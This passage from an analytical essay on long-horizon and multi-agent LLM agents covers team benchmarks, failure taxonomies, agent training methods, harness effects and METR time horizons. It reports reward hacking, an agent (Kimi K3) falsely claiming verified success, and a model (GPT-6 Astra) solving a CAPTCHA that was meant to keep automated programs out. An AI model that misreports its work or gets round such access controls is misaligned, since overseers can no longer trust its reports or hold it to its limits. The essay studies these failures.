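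| PlanCraft (crafting items in Minecraft) | 56.8% | −39.1% (hybrid) | −70.0% (independent) |

The average change across all teams and benchmarks was −0.3%. Teams did well in finance because one agent could read company filings while another followed the news and a third looked at operations. Even agents that never communicated gained 57%, so much of the benefit probably came from covering more material.

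PlanCraft shows the opposite case. To make a stone wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the blocks into place and crafted the item in three turns. A centralised team gave the recipe to one agent, an inventory check to another and the crafting to a third. Looking up the recipe took no time and every agent could already see the inventory, so only the crafting job was necessary. The other two used up rounds the team needed for the task.

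Kim and colleagues suggest, as a rule of thumb, that extra agents stop helping once a single agent succeeds more than about 45% of the time. Their results fit this only loosely. Decentralised teams gained a little on WorkBench, where the single agent scored 62.9%, but teams gained almost nothing on Terminal-Bench, where it scored 34.4%. Whether the task splits into separate parts seems to matter more than how well a single agent does.

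In the study, teams failed about 1.1 to 1.3 times as often as single agents. The study also reports error amplification of 17.2 times for independent teams and 4.4 times for centralised teams. These figures estimate the extra work that coordination failures cause, based on the tokens in the agents' records. They did not significantly predict performance once the researchers took other measures of coordination into account.

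Their statistical model picked the best design for 87% of the held-out combinations, compared with 20% for a random choice. It was much worse at predicting the scores themselves, explaining only about 37% of the variation. SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench contributed 20 tasks each, so the small differences on those benchmarks could easily be due to chance.

### Anthropic's research system

Holding the budget equal is the right way to isolate the effect of teamwork, but in practice people often use a team in order to spend more. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system*, from June 2025, describes a commercial system of this sort. It answers research questions in five stages:

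1. A lead agent plans the research and saves the plan outside its context window, because the software cuts off anything beyond 200,000 tokens.
2. It creates subordinate agents, usually three to five at a time, and writes a task for each.
3. Each subordinate searches the web in its own context window, judges what it finds, refines its searches and returns its findings.
4. The lead agent combines the findings and either orders more research or writes the report.
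5. A separate agent goes through the report and matches its claims to sources.

On Anthropic's internal test, a team of Claude Sonnet 4 agents led by Claude Opus 4 outperformed a single Opus 4 agent by 90.2%. One task was to find all the board members of the information technology companies in the S&P 500. The team divided the companies among its agents and found the answers, while the single agent searched for them one after another and failed.

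Anthropic's teams typically used nearly four times as many tokens as a single agent (about fifteen times as many as a chat, compared with about four). On BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts online, the number of tokens alone accounted for 80% of the variation in performance. Anthropic concludes that teams work mainly because they help use enough tokens on the problem. We therefore can't tell from the team's 90.2% advantage how much a single agent would have gained from using as many tokens, though one context window might not have held all the material.

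In early versions of the system, the lead agent delegated poorly, giving short instructions such as "research the semiconductor shortage". Given that instruction, one subordinate looked into the car industry's 2021 chip crisis, while two others both investigated 2025 supply chains. The remedy was to make the lead agent give each subordinate an objective, an output format, guidance on tools and sources, and clear boundaries.

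Some early runs created 50 subordinate agents for a simple question, or searched endlessly for sources that did not exist. Agents also distracted each other with too many updates, which is close to Kokotajlo's forecast except that the distraction came from other agents. Anthropic added rules about effort to the prompts, under which a simple fact needs one agent and three to ten tool calls, a comparison may need two to four agents, and only complex research should use more than ten agents.

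The lead agent waited for each group of subordinates to finish before it continued. This kept coordination simple, but the lead could not redirect a subordinate that had gone the wrong way, and one slow search could delay everything. Anthropic judged that teams were a poor fit for work with many dependencies between agents, including most coding.

### How teams fail

*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri and colleagues, 2025) is the broadest study of such failures. It identifies 14 kinds of failure, based on 150 records of team runs that experts labelled by hand. The experts' agreement scored 0.88, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The full collection has more than 1,600 labelled records from seven popular software frameworks for building agent teams.

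The table gives eleven of the 14 kinds and their shares of all the failures, which *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) also lists.

| Category | Failure | Share |
|---|---|---|
| System design | Repeating steps already done | 15.7% |
| | Disobeying the task's instructions | 11.8% |
| | Acting outside the assigned role | 1.5% |
| Misalignment between agents | Acting against its own stated reasoning | 13.2% |
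| | Leaving the assigned task | 7.4% |
| | Failing to ask for clarification | 6.8% |
| | Restarting the conversation | 2.2% |
| | Ignoring another agent's input | 1.9% |
| | Withholding information | 0.8% |
| Checking the result | Approving work that is wrong | 9.1% |
| | Stopping too early | 6.2% |

Misalignment between agents accounts for 32.3% of failures, but its largest component doesn't require a second agent. Ignoring or withholding information, the usual meaning of bad communication, accounts for less than 3%. Most of the common failures also occur in single agents. Repeating finished steps often reflects state loss, and leaving the assigned task is goal drift. Dividing the work evidently did not eliminate either problem in these systems. We can't tell from these percentages whether it made them worse without a comparison with single agents attempting the same tasks.

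They may also understate the problems with hand-overs. In the USB errand, the search agent withheld the delivery charge without breaking its instructions, and someone labelling the run might record only that the team disobeyed the task.

Which failures occur also depends on how much the agents share. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) catalogues the failures of agents that keep their contexts private. Several of Cemri's categories, such as loss of the conversation history and step repetition, have no counterpart there because they assume a shared process. Others get worse, including failing to ask for clarification and disobeying the task, which can appear as "scope distortion" in delegated work. Separate contexts also allow new failures, such as an agent never discovering that another has an ability it needs.

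Reviews and debates can make a team confidently wrong. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes two cases in which teams estimated probabilities. In one, the agents criticised each other's answers, and pressure to agree suppressed a correct minority view. In the other, a pipeline produced a confident estimate even though its later stages never checked whether the earlier ones had found substantial evidence.

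Debates between models can also move away from the original problem over several rounds, which *Stay Focused* (Becker et al., 2025) calls "problem drift". People who examined such debates most often blamed a lack of progress, poor feedback or unclear messages. This is goal drift spread over several agents, and more rounds give it more time to develop.

### Checking an answer without new evidence

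A reviewer that only rereads an answer can do harm as well as good. Suppose a model's first answers are right with probability p. A review changes a right answer to a wrong one with probability a, and a wrong answer to the right one with probability b. Accuracy after the review is

p(1 − a) + (1 − p)b,

which is higher than p only if b/a is greater than p/(1 − p). When half of the first answers are right, the reviewer only has to repair wrong answers at a higher rate than it spoils right ones. When 90% are right, it has to repair them at more than nine times that rate. A reviewer that fixes 30% of wrong answers and spoils only 5% of right ones would lower accuracy from 90% to 88.5%.

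Huang and colleagues found this kind of harm in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (2023). When they asked the models of the time to review their own reasoning without outside information, accuracy often fell. Some earlier successes had depended on using the correct answer to decide when to stop revising. That removes the risk of spoiling a right answer (a becomes 0), but the correct answer isn't available in real use.

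Models have since improved at catching their own mistakes. Developers now train them to do it, and thinking models often check their work before they answer. But the general caution still applies. In their July 2026 survey, Chen and colleagues list as one of the field's important findings that self-correction doesn't reliably improve reasoning without outside grounding.

Many of today's reviewers can run a program, open a file or look at the screen, which gives them evidence that the worker's answer didn't contain. In the USB errand, a reviewer that rereads "the stick costs $12" can only judge whether it sounds plausible, while one that opens the checkout page sees the $16 total. Agents can work longer without a person when checks like this take little time or compute and are nearly always right.

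### A C compiler by sixteen agents

In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* (2026), Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, took this approach to about its limit at the time. He had 16 copies of Claude Opus 4.6 write a compiler, a program that translates source code into instructions a processor can run. The compiler had to handle the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, and the agents had no internet access.

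The team had no manager, and its members sent each other no messages. Each agent ran in a loop:

1. It started with a fresh context window and its own copy of the project, and read the progress files.
2. It chose a task and claimed it by saving a small text file in a shared folder. If two agents claimed the same task, the version-control software made the second one choose another.
3. It did the work, merged in the other agents' changes, uploaded the result and deleted its claim.
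4. The harness started a new session, and the cycle began again.

Over two weeks and nearly 2,000 sessions, the agents read 2 billion tokens and wrote 140 million, which cost just under $20,000. An average session cost about $10 and involved reading about a million tokens. The agents produced a 100,000-line compiler that can build a working Linux 6.9 for three families of processors, with some outside help on one of them. It compiles the video game Doom and passes 99% of most compiler test suites.

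Carlini spent most of his effort on the tests and the rest of the agents' environment. An agent with an inaccurate test will solve the wrong problem, so he collected high-quality test suites and wrote new tests when he saw the agents making particular mistakes. He kept test output to a few lines and put the details in a separate file, so that the output would not fill the context window. The agents also could not keep track of time and would run tests for hours, so he added a fast option that ran 1% or 10% of the tests, with a different sample for each agent so that together they still covered everything.

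With hundreds of failing tests, the agents could easily work in parallel because each one picked a different failure. This stopped working when they reached the Linux kernel, which was one enormous task. All 16 agents ran into the same bug, fixed it and overwrote each other's fixes. The fraction of the work that could be done in parallel, f in Amdahl's law, had dropped to nearly zero.

Carlini found a way to split the task again. He used GCC, an established compiler, to compile most of the kernel's files, chosen at random, and left the rest to the new compiler. If the kernel then worked, the bug was not in the new compiler's share of the files. If it failed, the agent could hand some of those files back to GCC and narrow down the cause. Different agents could now look for different bugs in different files. (Some bugs appeared only when the new compiler handled two particular files together,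 and these needed a further search.)

The agents worked without supervision from one session to the next, but a person noticed that they were stuck and redesigned the work. The project was also unusually easy to check because it had large test suites and a finished compiler to compare against. Most projects a company would want to give to a team of agents have neither of these checks.

Better teamwork explains only part of the result. Carlini had tried the same project with earlier Claude models. Opus 4.5 was the first to produce a compiler that passed large test suites, but its compiler still couldn't compile any large real project.

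Specialised roles were useful mainly for upkeep. Agents often wrote code that duplicated existing code, so Carlini assigned one agent to merge the duplicates. Other agents worked on speed, documentation and the overall design. According to Willison (2026), Chris Lattner, who created the LLVM compiler system, later reviewed the code and was generally impressed.

Progress slowed as the compiler grew. Near the end, new features often broke old ones. Carlini set up automatic checks to block changes that broke working code, but he still couldn't get the agents to fix several of the remaining faults. The compiler's programs run less efficiently than those GCC produces with all its optimisations switched off. The compiler also fails on some projects, and its assembler and linker, which turn its output into a finished program, still have bugs.

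The agents could not complete one part of the task. An ordinary PC needs a small piece of 16-bit code to start Linux, and Linux limits that code to 32 kilobytes. The agents' version was more than 60 kilobytes, so their compiler calls GCC for that step.

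## How far training improves long chains

Claude Opus 4.6 got much further with Carlini's compiler than earlier Claude models had. But successive models differ in several ways at once, so the improvement doesn't show what training contributed. Kokotajlo claimed that fine-tuning would help less than people had hoped. A proper test of that claim would run the same starting model in the same harness before and after training. Comparisons close to this show large gains from some kinds of training and hardly any from others. They also show that part of what a model learns is specific to the tasks and harness it trained with.

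### Copying successful runs

The simplest way to train an agent is to record a stronger model completing tasks, discard the failures, and fine-tune a weaker model to predict what the stronger one wrote. *FireAct* (Chen, Shu and colleagues, 2023) did this with 500 successful runs in which GPT-4 answered HotpotQA questions using a Google search tool. The share of questions answered exactly right rose from 14.8% to 26.2% for Llama-2-7B, a small model from Meta, and from 31.4% to 39.2% for GPT-3.5. The models used the same search tool before and after training, but only the untrained models had worked examples in their prompts.

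The training also made GPT-3.5 better at coping with a faulty tool. When half of the searches returned nothing, the untrained model's score fell from 31.4% to 20.8%, and the trained model's from 39.2% to 33.6%. When half returned a random result from another search, the untrained model scored 22.6% and the trained model 37.2%. The likely reason, according to *FireAct*, is that GPT-4's successful runs included useless search results and sensible reactions to them.

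In *AgentTuning*, Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained Llama 2 models on a wider range of tasks. Their training data combined ordinary chatbot conversations with 1,866 runs, most of them by GPT-4, on six kinds of task such as household chores, online shopping and database queries. Training raised the smallest model's completion rate in the ALFWorld household game from 2% to 84%, compared with 78% for GPT-4. The untrained models had often failed by repeating themselves or choosing actions that did not exist, and training made these mistakes much rarer. So by 2023, ordinary fine-tuning could already remove some of the crudest failures on familiar kinds of task.

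Training helped less on kinds of task it did not include. The next table gives scores on six of these, scaled so that the average of all the models compared is 1.

| Training data | Llama 2, 7 billion parameters | Llama 2, 70 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.38 | 0.51 |
| Conversations only | 0.64 | 0.98 |
| Agent runs only | 0.09 | 0.87 |
| Both | 0.67 | 1.40 |

Training the small model on both agent runs and conversations helped it barely more than training it on conversations alone, and training it only on agent runs made it worse than no training. The large model gained a lot from both. Zeng and colleagues suggest that a model may need to be a certain size to carry agent skills over to new tasks.

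### Practice on the student's own mistakes

Imitation brings back exposure bias, now in actions rather than words. A student that opens the wrong file on turn 5 may be in a position by turn 30 that none of its training examples resemble. *Imitation Learning for Multi-turn LM Agents via On-policy Expert Corrections* (2025) measured this drift by converting the history at each turn into a list of numbers and computing the distance between the student's histories and the expert's. The distance grew during a run, even after the student had trained to imitate the expert, while the expert's own runs stayed close to one another.

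In DAgger, a method by Ross and colleagues, an expert advises the learner in situations the learner has reached on its own. The method is now practical for text because a stronger language model can cheaply serve as the expert.

In *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents*, Li, Qiang and colleagues (2026) compared several kinds of training using the same harness. Two small Qwen3 models had to fix bugs in real software, with a 30-billion-parameter coding model as their teacher. In the DAgger version, either the student or the teacher takes each turn, and the teacher acts less often as training goes on. On every turn, the teacher also records what it would do, and the student learns to predict it. The table shows the share of tasks solved on SWE-bench Verified.

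| Training | 4-billion-parameter model | 8-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.2% | 7.7% |
| Reinforcement learning on whole tasks | 11.6% | 8.2% |
| Imitation of the teacher's successful runs | 22.9% | 23.4% |
| Student acts, teacher grades each token | 23.4% | 26.2% |
| Student starts the run, teacher finishes it | 24.5% | 27.3% |
| DAgger, with student and teacher taking turns | 27.3% | 29.8% |

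This is strong evidence that fine-tuning alone can double or triple an agent's success rate. (The reinforcement-learning result is not comparable with the others, because that method used only 293 training tasks while the rest drew on 2,338.)

Much of the gain from plain imitation came from learning to finish. The 4-billion-parameter model submitted a fix for 52% of the tasks before training and 98% after imitation. About 21% of its submitted fixes were right before training, 23% after imitation and 28% after DAgger. The untrained model may have submitted fixes mainly for easier tasks, which would inflate its 21%. Still, plain imitation seems to have taught the small model more about completing the procedure than about finding the right solution.

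The researchers also measured how far the student's choices differed from the teacher's in situations the student had reached on its own. During imitation, the difference shrank at first and then grew as training continued, but with DAgger it stayed small.

*ReTerm* (2026) trains a student model to recover from its failed attempts at command-line tasks. It restores the exact state in which an attempt failed and has a stronger teacher model continue from there. After filtering, this yields about 10,000 recoveries for the student to learn from. The teacher follows detailed recovery instructions, but the student's training examples contain only a minimal prompt, so that the student doesn't depend on those instructions.

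### Rewarding correct answers

Reinforcement learning needs a way to score attempts, but no teacher to imitate. OpenAI used it to train o1, the first widely known thinking model, released in September 2024. According to OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), o1 learned through training to notice and correct its mistakes, break hard steps into simpler ones, and try another approach when one was failing. On the 2024 AIME, it solved 74% of problems with one attempt at each, compared with 12% for GPT-4o. Its accuracy rose steadily with more reinforcement learning and more time to think. The comparison with GPT-4o doesn't isolate the effect of training, because o1 also wrote much more before it answered and the two models may differ in other ways.

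*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes a similar method in full. The model answers the same question 16 times, and a program checks each final answer. If rᵢ is the reward for attempt i, the attempt's advantage is

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards.

Suppose 4 of the 16 attempts are right and earn 1, and the rest earn 0. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each right attempt has an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. The update makes every token in the right attempts more likely and every token in the wrong ones less likely, in proportion to these advantages. Two other terms limit how much a single update can change the model. If all 16 attempts succeed or all fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question. This method is called group relative policy optimization (GRPO).

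DeepSeek applied reinforcement learning directly to a model that had learned only to predict text, without first showing it examples of good reasoning. The program rewarded only correct answers and a format that kept the reasoning separate from the answer. Accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. The starting model and the prompt stayed the same, so this is much cleaner evidence than the o1 comparison that training itself can greatly improve a chain of notes.

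During training, the model's answers grew longer, and it began to check its work and explore alternatives without being told to. At one point its use of the word "wait" rose suddenly. A natural explanation is that an attempt with a corrected mistake earns the same reward as a flawless one, while an attempt with an uncorrected mistake earns nothing. If checking leads to more right answers, training makes it more common. Imitating polished solutions can't teach this, because they contain few mistakes to correct. Learning to check and correct may also partly explain why thinking models resisted self-conditioning in the running-total experiment.

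In the year that Kokotajlo's forecast describes, one kind of fine-tuning helped far more than he predicted, at least for chains of notes that fit in one context window and end in an answer a program can check. On the AIME 2024 math test, R1 scored 79.8%, while DeepSeek-V3, an ordinary chat model built on the same base, scored 39.2%. The gain was smaller on SWE-bench Verified, a test of software work, where R1 scored 49.2% and V3 scored 42.0%. DeepSeek attributed this to having very little reinforcement-learning data for software engineering. The software test also used a fixed sequence of steps instead of an open-ended loop, so it shows little about whether R1 could stay on course as an agent.

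### One reward for hundreds of steps

The same method can train an agent on whole tasks with tools. The agent works until it submits its result, and a program then runs the tests. Suppose the agent spends 200 steps on a bug, including twenty reading irrelevant files. GRPO gives every token in all 200 steps the same credit if the tests pass and the same blame if they fail. Working out which steps deserve the credit or blame is known as the credit assignment problem.

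Useful habits occur more often in successes than in failures, so in principle they still stand out over many runs, but the number of runs needed can be very large. Suppose that reproducing a bug before editing the code raises an agent's success rate from 40% to 50%. Detecting that difference from final results takes about 200 runs with the habit and 200 without it (for a gap of two standard errors). If the habit adds only one percentage point, it takes about 20,000 of each. In a longer task, each step tends to matter less and each run takes more time.

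Long tasks also produce fewer successes to learn from. A chain that gets 99% of its steps right and can't repair mistakes completes about 1% of 460-step tasks. At that success rate, 85% of groups of 16 attempts contain no successes, and these groups give GRPO no training signal. The reinforcement-learning run in the Qwen3 comparison used tasks of moderate difficulty for this reason, but it still added only half a percentage point or less.

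Other attempts have done better, but the results vary widely. *Finding the Right Fit* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) cites Polar, a system that can run reinforcement learning through any existing harness. The same Qwen model gained 0.6 percentage points when trained in Qwen Code, its developer's own harness, and 22.6 points when trained in OpenAI's Codex. The model may already have known how to work in Qwen Code, in which case much of the gain in Codex came from getting used to unfamiliar tools.

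Rewards for individual steps would give the model more to learn from. The survey by Chen and colleagues traces this approach to a study of mathematical reasoning by Lightman and colleagues, in which a judge trained on scores for every step of a solution was significantly better than one trained on scores for only the final answer. The study used 800,000 human labels, too many to collect for each new kind of agent task, so most later methods generate the step scores automatically. An automatic judge may reward steps that merely look plausible, so some methods check its scores against a search or other outside evidence.

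Another approach trains a second network, a critic, to estimate the chance of success at each point in a run. If V is the critic's estimate, a step that earns no reward of its own contributes

V(after the step) − V(before the step).

Finding the faulty line of code might raise the critic's estimate from 0.4 to 0.6, a contribution of +0.2, while reading an irrelevant file would barely change it. The critic learns these estimates from final results too, so they can be wrong, but it can apply what it learns from one run to similar points in others.

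### Training a model to write its own notes

Compaction makes credit assignment even harder, because a summary can ruin a run long after the model wrote it. Until recently, developers mostly left summarising to a prompt in the harness. In *CompactionRL*, Li, Hou and colleagues (2026) trained the model to summarise by applying the task's final reward to its summaries as well as its actions. They didn't reward good summaries separately, because a hand-made measure might miss the details that turn out to matter.

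Before training, the researchers kept the agent fixed and changed only the model that wrote its summaries. On a sample of 200 SWE-bench Verified tasks, the agent solved 49.0% with the worst summariser, 50.5% with its own summaries, and 55.5% with the best summariser. The difference between the best and worst is 13 tasks, and some of it could be chance.

The training raised the score of GLM-4.5-Air, an open Chinese model, from 59.8% to 66.4% on SWE-bench Verified and from 21.3% to 26.2% on Terminal-Bench 2.0. A smaller model, GLM-4.7-Flash, gained 5.5 points on the first benchmark and 6.7 on the second. The untrained models used the same harness and also wrote summaries, so these gains come from training, but they may reflect better programming as well as better note-keeping. The method has since been used in training a much larger model, GLM-5.2.

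The training software processes each context window separately. If it simply placed the final reward at the end of every window, a summary from the first window would be credited as if it had led directly to the result, however much work followed. *CompactionRL* corrects for this by reducing the credit according to how many tokens the model wrote in later windows. *RECAP* (2026) argues that the final reward is a poor guide to any single summary, since the outcome also depends on many later actions and perhaps on later summaries. It adds a training signal that evaluates each compaction directly.

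OpenAI had already announced a commercial model with this kind of training. *Building more with GPT‑5.1‑Codex‑Max* (2025) describes it as the company's first model "natively trained to operate across multiple context windows" through compaction, and reports internal runs of more than 24 hours. The model scored 77.9% on SWE-bench Verified and 58.1% on Terminal-Bench 2.0, compared with 73.7% and 52.8% for its predecessor. We can't tell from these figures how much the compaction training helped, because the new model was also built on a newer underlying model and was allowed to think for longer.

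Standard benchmarks may not test note-keeping much. When Li, Zhou and colleagues ran the Chinese model Kimi K3 on 63 hard command-line tasks, only one task made its history long enough to trigger compaction. Compaction reduced 1,450 messages to three, and about 834,000 tokens to 7,800. The summary kept the location of the output file, the scores measured so far, the rejected alternatives and the point at which to resume. The agent failed the task, but not because it had lost its place.

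### Longer tasks and tasks without tests

There is little direct evidence on whether a model trained on tasks of one length can handle much longer ones. *CompactionRL* allowed at most three compactions per run in both training and testing, so its results don't show whether training would still help over thirty. OpenAI's 24-hour runs are longer than any in these experiments, but the company published no comparison with the same model before training. The gap between student and expert grows over a run, which suggests that imitation, at least, becomes less reliable as tasks get longer.

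Training on one task helps unevenly with other tasks of similar length. Training on HotpotQA raised GPT-3.5's score on another set of search questions from 40.8% to 44.0%. It barely helped on a broad multiple-choice exam and slightly lowered the score on yes-or-no questions, probably because the questions and answers in both differed in style from HotpotQA's.

Models are harder to train on work that a program can't check. DeepSeek scored answers in mathematics and code with fixed rules. For general requests, it used reward models, which are networks trained to predict which of two responses is better. A model can learn to get high scores from a reward model without giving better answers, which is a form of reward hacking. DeepSeek found that training with reward models for too long could lead to reward hacking, so it used them only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in its final stage of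 training.

Human judgments similarly suggest that reinforcement learning on checkable problems doesn't improve everything a model does. People who compared anonymous answers preferred o1-preview, an early version of o1, to GPT-4o by a large margin for questions that needed a lot of reasoning, but did not prefer it for some language tasks.

### False reports of success

An agent that stops too early usually reports that it has finished. Li, Zhou and colleagues read all 45 of Kimi K3's failures on the 63 command-line tasks. The agent wrote a final report in 35 of them, and each time it claimed to have verified all the requirements. Even if all 18 successful runs ended with the same claim, only about a third of the claims would be true.

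In three of the 35 cases, the agent noticed a discrepancy but explained it away, for example as a fault in its own test. Each time, it later failed the official test on that same point. The other false reports mostly reflect a harder problem. The agents never see the official test, so they have to write their own, and a model that has misunderstood the task can repeat the misunderstanding in its test.

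One task was to design a game console whose picture had to match a reference exactly. Kimi K3 made real repairs and got close. It then compared one frame of its own simulation with a different frame of the console's output, found no difference, and reported a perfect match, although 123 of the 61,440 pixels were wrong. When the harness prompted it to check every requirement again, it repeated the same faulty comparison for seven more turns. In another harness, the same model fixed the remaining fault and passed. These runs can't show whether training made false reports more or less common, because there was no untrained version for comparison.

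A flawed test can also reward work that doesn't solve the problem. Chen and colleagues describe an audit of SWE-bench, the larger benchmark that includes SWE-bench Verified. For 33% of the successful fixes the auditors examined, the bug report or its comments already contained the solution. Another 31% passed only because the tests were too weak. Excluding both kinds reduced one leading system's score from 12.5% to 4.0%. Training that rewarded such fixes would count them all as successes, although these percentages are not rates of deliberate cheating. OpenAI also mentions "interesting instances of reward hacking" in its tests of o1 but doesn't say in its announcement how frequent they were.

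A reward can measure the result accurately and still favour the wrong behaviour. In three runs that Li, Zhou and colleagues examined, each in a different harness, GPT-6 Astra came across a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep out automated programs. Each time, it stopped and asked the user to solve the puzzle. Two of the harnesses ended the run there, with a score of zero. The third sent two automatic messages telling the model to continue. The model then installed speech-recognition software, solved the audio version of the puzzle and completed the task for full marks. Selecting training examples by score alone would keep this run and discard the two in which the model left the decision to a person.

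### The model or the harness?

Chen and colleagues argue that the harness, not the model, often limits how long a task an agent can complete, but they list how to divide credit between the two as an open problem. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post from early 2026, suggests instead that the growth of reinforcement learning explains why the length of task that models can complete has risen faster since 2024.

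Experiments that keep the model fixed, such as the one by Ma and colleagues, confirm that harnesses matter. *Harness-Zero* (2026) reports an average of 68.6% over six model-task combinations with a minimal harness, and 78.1% with an automatically improved one. The average reached 81.1% when a second copy of the same model supervised the work, using guidance adapted from the improved harness. *Mingbird* (2026) reports that, in a comparison of three harnesses and five models on GAIA, scores for the same model differed by up to 28 points.

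Li, Zhou and colleagues changed both, running five models in four harnesses that work with any model, on three benchmarks. The table gives the share of 63 Terminal-Bench 4 tasks completed, with a time limit of eight hours per task. The averages are calculated from the published scores.

| Model | OpenHands | DeepSeek Harness | PI | openJiuwen | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 49% | 52% | 60% | 54% | 54% |
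| Claude Opus 5 | 57% | 35% | 30% | 41% | 41% |
| GLM-5.3 | 41% | 43% | 32% | 41% | 39% |
| Kimi K3 | 11% | 17% | 11% | 29% | 17% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 3% | 10% | 6% | 8% | 7% |
| Average | 32% | 31% | 28% | 35% | 32% |

The model averages differ by 47 points and the harness averages by only 7, so the model mattered far more than the harness on these tasks. But a harness that suits one model can be a poor choice for another. Claude Opus 5 beat GPT-6 Astra by 8 points in OpenHands and lost to it by 30 in PI. The researchers ran each task only once, so gaps of a few points may be chance, but a 38-point swing is hard to explain by chance.

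The balance was different on TUA-Bench, a set of general computer tasks with a 40-minute limit, where average scores differed by 7 points between models and 6 between harnesses. How much the model matters relative to the harness therefore depends on the tasks and on how different the models are to begin with. *MedicalHarness* (2026) describes a way to separate the effects of the model, the harness and their combination from random variation between runs, which requires running each task several times.

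The combination matters partly because the model can fix a failure only when the harness reveals it. In a sample of 192 moments from the run records when something had visibly gone wrong, the model decided how to respond in 180 without prompting from the harness, and it usually fixed the problem. But PI sets no time limit on commands, so when Kimi K3 once started an image editor that waited forever for input, the run hung until time ran out. openJiuwen stopped the command after five minutes, and the model worked out the cause and passed. GPT-6 Astra set its own time limits on more than half of its commands in PI, so it needed this help less.

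Swapping a trained model's harness is not a neutral test, though, because the change itself can lower performance. Mu, Shen and Shu (2026), in *Your Policy Is Secretly a Harness*, trained a 2-billion-parameter model to use simple web pages until it completed 85.0% of tasks. When they reversed the order of the fields in each page's description, leaving the information and available actions unchanged, its success rate fell to 19.2%.

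Mu and colleagues separate two quantities:

performance = ceiling − mismatch.

The ceiling is the best that any model could do with a given harness, and the mismatch is how much a particular model loses by using that harness imperfectly. Reversing the fields left the ceiling at 0.438, on a scale that also subtracts a penalty for departing from the original model's behaviour. The mismatch rose from 0.015 to 0.484, so performance fell from 0.423 to −0.046. A new harness can change both the ceiling and the mismatch, but training in a fixed harness can reduce only the mismatch.

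A better harness can therefore look worse at first. When Mu and colleagues let the model make two clicks in one decision, the ceiling rose slightly, but the mismatch rose about ten times as much and the success rate dropped. After the same amount of further training in each harness, the version trained in the new one did best.

Large commercial models seem to depend less on a particular interface. Claude Opus 5 got its best score with Anthropic's own harness, Claude Code, on two of the three benchmarks, but did better with OpenHands on Terminal-Bench 4. GPT-6 Astra never got its best score with OpenAI's Codex.

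Training can also move work from the harness into the model. *Harness-Zero* trains a model to behave as it did with an elaborate harness, then runs it in a minimal one. *Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations* (2026) investigates when this should be possible for a model of the same size. One potential obstacle is that a model working alone may need to write out more steps of reasoning to replace the many calls the harness makes to it.

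## How reliable agents are on long tasks

Training and better harnesses have let agents finish much longer tasks, but Kokotajlo's last claim was about reliability. It was that in 2024 nobody would be able to get agents "to do OK all the time" on most tasks. Testing this requires measuring both how long a task agents can complete and how often they succeed at tasks of that length. METR's time horizon combines the two.

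### How METR measures a time horizon

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how the organisation turns test results into a horizon:

1. METR pays skilled professionals, with about five years of experience on average, to do the tasks. They generally get the same instructions as the AI agents. The length of a task is the geometric mean of their successful times, so if one person took one hour and another took four, the task counts as two hours long. Some tasks have no reliable times, and METR uses estimates for them.
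2. An agent attempts every task six times, within limits on tokens and time, and a program scores the results. Reviewers then look for runs that exploited a flaw in the task instead of solving it.
3. METR fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the length of the task, and reads the 50% and 80% horizons off it.

The curve is logistic in the logarithm of task length, which means that it has the form

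S(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β),

where t is the length of the task, h is the 50% horizon, and β controls how steeply success falls as tasks get longer.

A two-hour horizon measures how difficult a task is, not how long the agent works, since agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. METR's typical long task is more like debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals new problems that make sense only to someone who knows what has already been tried. METR wouldn't count a thousand one-hour math problems as a thousand-hour task, because many people could divide them up.

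An agent relies heavily on its notes during a long task, but it can also fail the task through lack of skill. Time horizons therefore can't show how many failures drift caused. Vending-Bench comes closer to isolating drift, because each of its jobs is easy but the run is long.

### From minutes to a working week

Ziegler, Barnes, Chan and other METR researchers introduced the 50% horizon in March 2025. They put it at around 50 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and found that the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, from January 2026, enlarged the set of tasks from 170 to 228 and revised many of the estimates. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6, which came out soon afterwards.

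| Model | 50% horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 5 minutes | 3 to 10 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1 hour 46 minutes |
| o3 | 2 hours | 1 hour 14 minutes to 3 hours 21 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 3 hours 34 minutes | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 hours 20 minutes | 2 hours 50 minutes to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | about 12 hours | 5 to 66 hours |

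(METR corrected a statistical mistake in March 2026, so the figures from January may have shifted a little.)

GPT-4o was one of the leading models of 2024, the year of Kokotajlo's forecast. An agent that fails half of all five-minute tasks is not dependable, so this part of the forecast was right for that year.

By May 2026, METR was warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable, because the best models could do most of its tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's next update, came out on 20 November and added open-ended tasks and tasks that would take people far longer than the old ones. According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and the length of task that models can finish doubles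 roughly every 3.6 months.

The horizon grows about threefold in a year if it doubles every seven months, and tenfold if it doubles every 3.6 months. The faster rate fits the two reports, which are 20 months apart and show the horizon rising from 50 minutes to 40 hours, or about 5.6 doublings. In January 2026, shortly before joining METR, Cotra forecast a shorter horizon of about 24 hours by the end of the year and gave 40 hours as the 80th percentile.

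### Half the time and four times in five

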